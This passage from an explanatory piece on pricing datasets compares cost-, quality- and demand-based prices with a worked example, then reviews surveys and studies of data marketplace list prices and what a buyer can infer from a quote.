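| Single monopoly price of 70 | 2 | 140 | 30 | 70 |
| Cost-based price of 33.3 | 3 | 100 | 110 | 30 |
| Cost-based price times a quality score of 1.1 | 3 | 110 | 100 | 30 |
| Fully personalised prices | 5 | 240 | 0 | 0 |

The last three numbers in each row add up to 240, the dataset's total worth to the five buyers. When the cost-based price replaces the monopoly price, the seller loses 40 but buyers gain 80, because a third buyer now gets data they would otherwise have gone without.

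The quality score moves 10 from the buyers to the seller and changes nothing else. The buyers' values already reflect how good the data are, so a high score doesn't make the dataset worth more to them. A higher score can hurt the seller. A score of 1.25 raises the price to 41.7, the third buyer leaves, and the other two pay 83.3 in total, less than the dataset cost.

Personalised prices serve every buyer but leave them no surplus, and both results follow from the seller's ability to tell buyers apart. The seller will accept 10 from the last buyer only if it can stop the other four from paying 10 as well. A seller that knows its customers well enough to do this also knows that the first would pay 100, and charges that buyer 100.

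A seller can charge each buyer only part of what the data are worth to that buyer. At 41.7 percent of that value, the seller would recover its cost of 100, all five buyers would get the data, and together they would keep 140, but a monopolist would charge a higher percentage. Only the largest buyer would prefer the cost-based price to the 41.7 percent price, because it would keep 66.7 instead of 58.3.

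The comparison also depends on whether the dataset already exists. If it would cost 150 to produce, a cost-based rule leads to no dataset and no surplus, while the shared licence at 62.5 percent of each buyer's value would leave the buyers with a surplus of 90.

### What each method needs, and how it can fail

| | Cost-based | Quality-based | Demand-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information needed | The seller's costs and the number of buyers at each price | Quality scores and a price per point | What the data are worth to each buyer |
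| Who can distort the price | The seller, by inflating its costs | The seller, by improving scores without improving the data; whoever chooses the weights | Buyers, by understating their gains; sellers, by entering copies; whoever runs the valuation |
| Does it cover the cost of making the data? | Yes, if enough buyers will pay the resulting price | Only if the price per point happens to be high enough | Yes, if the seller can collect enough of what the data are worth |
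| What happens if the seller has no rival | The seller ignores the rule unless a law or contract imposes it | The seller raises the price per point | The seller can take most or all of the gain |

Sellers know their own costs, and buyers know what they expect to earn, so under both cost-based and demand-based prices the side with the best information also has the most to gain from misreporting it. The 41.7 percent rule uses cost to set the total and value to set each buyer's share, so it would need honest accounts from the seller and honest valuations from the buyers.

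### What the surveys conclude

None of the main surveys of data pricing ranks the three methods. Pei lists six desirable properties: truthful bidding, maximum revenue, fair division of the payment among sellers, freedom from arbitrage, privacy and fast computation. None of these measures how much buyers gain after paying. *A Survey on Data Markets* has a longer list that includes social welfare, the total benefit to everyone in the market. Fully personalised prices would do very well on both revenue and social welfare, even though the five buyers would pay as much as the data is worth to them.

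Pei comes closest to choosing among the three kinds of price. He presents "linking price to value", through versioning, as the core idea for keeping cheap copying from driving prices down. This in effect favours demand-based pricing, but for the seller's benefit rather than the buyer's.

Zhang and colleagues (2023) criticise an earlier classification for being general enough to fit any product. They sort pricing methods by who is trading. When a broker sells to companies, the price should reflect what the data add to their business, and when it buys from individuals, the price should reflect the privacy they give up. They recommend paying per use for occasional customers, and a fixed fee plus a charge for extra use for those who can't predict their needs. If a subscription costs 1,000 dollars a month and single records cost 2 dollars, for example, a buyer that needs fewer than 500 records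 a month should pay per record.

Other classifications group prices differently. *Multi-Party Data Pricing for Complex Data Trading Markets* lists pricing by raw data, by query, by model and by quality. The first three are things the seller delivers, while quality is a basis for setting the price, so a raw dataset priced by quality belongs in two groups. The cloud computing survey that Pei cites divides prices into cost-based, value-based and market-based, with no separate category for quality.

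*DaDaDa* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers three approaches common in valuing property, based on cost, expected income and the prices of similar items. It rejects cost because data are almost free to copy, and income because it is too hard to predict. The objection to cost seems too quick, because it overlooks what a replacement would cost the buyer. The paper prefers comparison with similar products, which is practical, but any monopoly mark-up in the old prices carries over into the new one.

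The labels overlap so much that a buyer learns little from hearing that a price is "quality-based". Asking what change would lower the price would be more informative.

### Experiments on the same data

No published experiment seems to have priced the same dataset by cost, by quality and by demand and compared the results for buyers. The simulated "fairshare" market for language-model data is the closest, but all the prices it compared depended on the data's value. It therefore tested how much of that value buyers should pay, not whether value is a better basis for pricing than cost or quality.

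The accompanying proof also assumes a case that favours buyers. *Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, assumes that the buyer's budget is on average smaller than the data's worth. This leaves out the rich developer that would have to pay full value.

A proper test would need the seller's real costs, an independent audit of quality and the true gains of several buyers, all for the same dataset. Companies have good commercial reasons to keep most of this secret.

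### What data marketplaces charge

A data marketplace is a website where many sellers list their data products. *A Survey of Data Marketplaces and their Business Models* (Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris, 2022) covers 190 companies that trade data and lists pricing as an open research question.

*Understanding the Price of Data in Commercial Data Marketplaces*, by Andrés Azcoitia, Iordanou and Laoutaris, is the best-known study of actual prices. They collected descriptions of 215,075 products from ten marketplaces and 30 individual sellers. Most came from one marketplace of free data. Only 11,823 cost money, and 4,162 of those had a clear price. Many were lists of business contacts or market reports, which companies buy for marketing or investment as well as for training models.

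Subscriptions cost up to 150,000 dollars a month, with a median of 1,417. One-off purchases cost up to 500,000 dollars, with a median of 2,176. Two months of the median subscription cost more than the median one-off purchase, although Andrés Azcoitia and colleagues describe one-off products as more expensive. A buyer should compare the total cost over the time it expects to use the data. If a seller offers the same files both ways and the licence allows the buyer to keep them, one month's subscription may be the cheapest way to get them.

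Products that cost less than $100 a month were often cleaned-up versions of public data, such as the quarterly reports that companies file with the US financial regulator. This fits the theory that free substitutes hold prices down.

#### Which features predict the price

Andrés Azcoitia and colleagues then trained models to predict prices from the product descriptions, leaving out the sellers' names. The table shows how much of the variation in prices (on a logarithmic scale) the best model explained.

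| Kind of data | Variation explained | Most useful features |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | 85% | Amount of data, by a wide margin; delivery method; how often the seller updates the data |
| Marketing | 86% | Amount of data; whether the buyer can follow one person's activity or identify companies; location; countries covered |
| Healthcare | 78% | Subject, such as hospitals or clinical trials; update rate; file format |
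| All products | 84% | Subject and amount of data |

No single feature had a straight-line relationship with price across the whole market, but individual sellers' prices were much more predictable. The 2021 version of the study, *What Is the Price of Data?* (Andrés Azcoitia, Iordanou and Laoutaris, 2021), describes one seller of podcast data that charged about 50 cents per podcast and another that sold mobile network data in price tiers based on the size of each country's economy. This tiered pricing looks like a rough form of demand-based pricing, since companies probably earn more from network data about a rich country.

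The 2021 version also examined the 33 products that cost more than $30,000 a month. Twenty had daily updates, and only four included more than two years of history. Buyers of these products were apparently paying for fresh information, but a developer training a model may care more about a long archive.

Accuracy hardly appears in these results because the listings don't measure it. The closest features were words such as "quality" and "accurate" in descriptions of marketing data, which show only what the seller advertised. Andrés Azcoitia and colleagues knew of no study that had worked out from real prices how much buyers pay for each aspect of quality.

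#### Newer measurements

In July 2026, Sun and colleagues published a larger dataset of 16,147 products on nine marketplaces, five of them Chinese. About 42 percent of the products are free, 28 percent require negotiation and 31 percent have a stated price. The marketplaces differ widely. Almost every product on the Zhejiang exchange has a stated price, while none on the Shanghai exchange does.

Most subscriptions cost between 100 and 100,000 dollars a year, most one-off purchases between 10 and 10,000 dollars, and most single uses between 1 cent and 100 dollars. The seller's description was the best predictor of price within each group. Update frequency and the countries covered also helped predict subscription prices, and the number of data fields helped predict single-use prices.

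The best model explained 83 percent of the variation in prices, but this figure makes prices look more predictable than they are. The strongest predictor was how the buyer pays, so much of the model's accuracy comes from separating single uses that cost a few cents from subscriptions that cost thousands of dollars.

Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-guided relational learning for data product pricing*, avoided this by studying each form of payment separately, using 6,241 products from AWS, Datarade and Alibaba Cloud. For subscriptions, the type of model that did best for Sun and colleagues explained only 36 percent of the variation in price. The two studies used different products and features, so the form of payment may not account for the whole difference between their results. A new model that also used links between products, sellers and industries explained 68 percent of the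 variation in subscription prices.

Even the better model was typically off by a factor of about 1.9. If it predicts 1,000 dollars a month, the listed price could easily be 540 or 1,860. A buyer could use the model to spot a price ten times too high, but not one 50 percent too high. Gao and colleagues report that broadly similar products often differ in price by a factor of ten.

In Gao and colleagues' model, the most useful links were between products from the same seller, which they see as consistent with sellers charging more for a trusted brand. It could also mean that sellers price all their products by one rule, as the podcast company did, so that a model can predict some of a seller's prices from the others whether or not the brand matters. Or the seller may control data that nobody else has, and we can't tell a good reputation from a monopoly by the links alone.

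### Why list prices reveal neither cost nor value

A list price is only an offer, and none of these studies shows how many customers, if any, bought each product. Sun and colleagues note that private discounts and special contracts usually can't be seen either. Even a confirmed sale, such as a reported licensing deal, would show only that the data was worth at least its price to that buyer.

List prices are no better evidence of cost, because a monopolist charges the same for a finished dataset whatever it cost to make. A statistical model can predict these prices very well without cost data, because it learns what sellers usually charge.

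The products with public prices are also a poor sample of data held by monopolists. Almost half the paid products in the 2026 collection had no stated price. Sellers with unique data have the most to gain from negotiating with each customer, so they probably sell many of these products. The highest one-off price that Andrés Azcoitia and colleagues found was half a million dollars, far below the largest licensing deals between publishers and AI developers.

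Buyers often can't check the data either. Sun and colleagues could download public samples for only 255 of the 16,147 products, all on Datarade. For most of the rest, buyers have to rely on the seller's description unless they ask for a test.

### What a buyer can infer from a quote

Suppose a seller quotes a price of 70 and says it is based on costs. The buyer should ask for the total cost, the margin and the expected number of customers, because different combinations can produce the same price. A cost of 100 with a 40 percent margin and two customers gives 70, but so does a cost of 150 with the same margin and three customers. The buyer could also ask for a refund if more customers sign up than the seller expected. Knowing the total cost also helps the buyer estimate what a replacement would cost. The quote doesn't show how much the data would improve the buyer's model.

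A quality-based quote is useful mainly for comparing datasets. Suppose the dataset priced at 70 scores 80 points and another priced at 36 scores 60. The choice depends on the price of the extra 20 points, which is 34, or 1.70 per point, rather than on the average prices per point of 0.875 and 0.60. If the same auditor scored both datasets, the buyer can decide whether the extra points are worth that much for its task. The score doesn't help the buyer judge the price if no other dataset would suit the task.

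A buyer can infer from a demand-based quote roughly how much the seller thinks the data are worth to that buyer. If the seller is trying to take the whole gain, a quote of 70 implies an estimate of about 70. If the contract gives the seller half the gain, the same quote implies an estimate of about 140. A buyer that has run its own tests can check the estimate, but has no reason to tell the seller if it is too low.

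If the seller drops its price from 70 to 50 after the buyer refuses, its reserve price is at most 50 and may be much lower. If the seller keeps its price at 70, its reserve price may still be lower, because it may worry that its other customers would hear about a discount.
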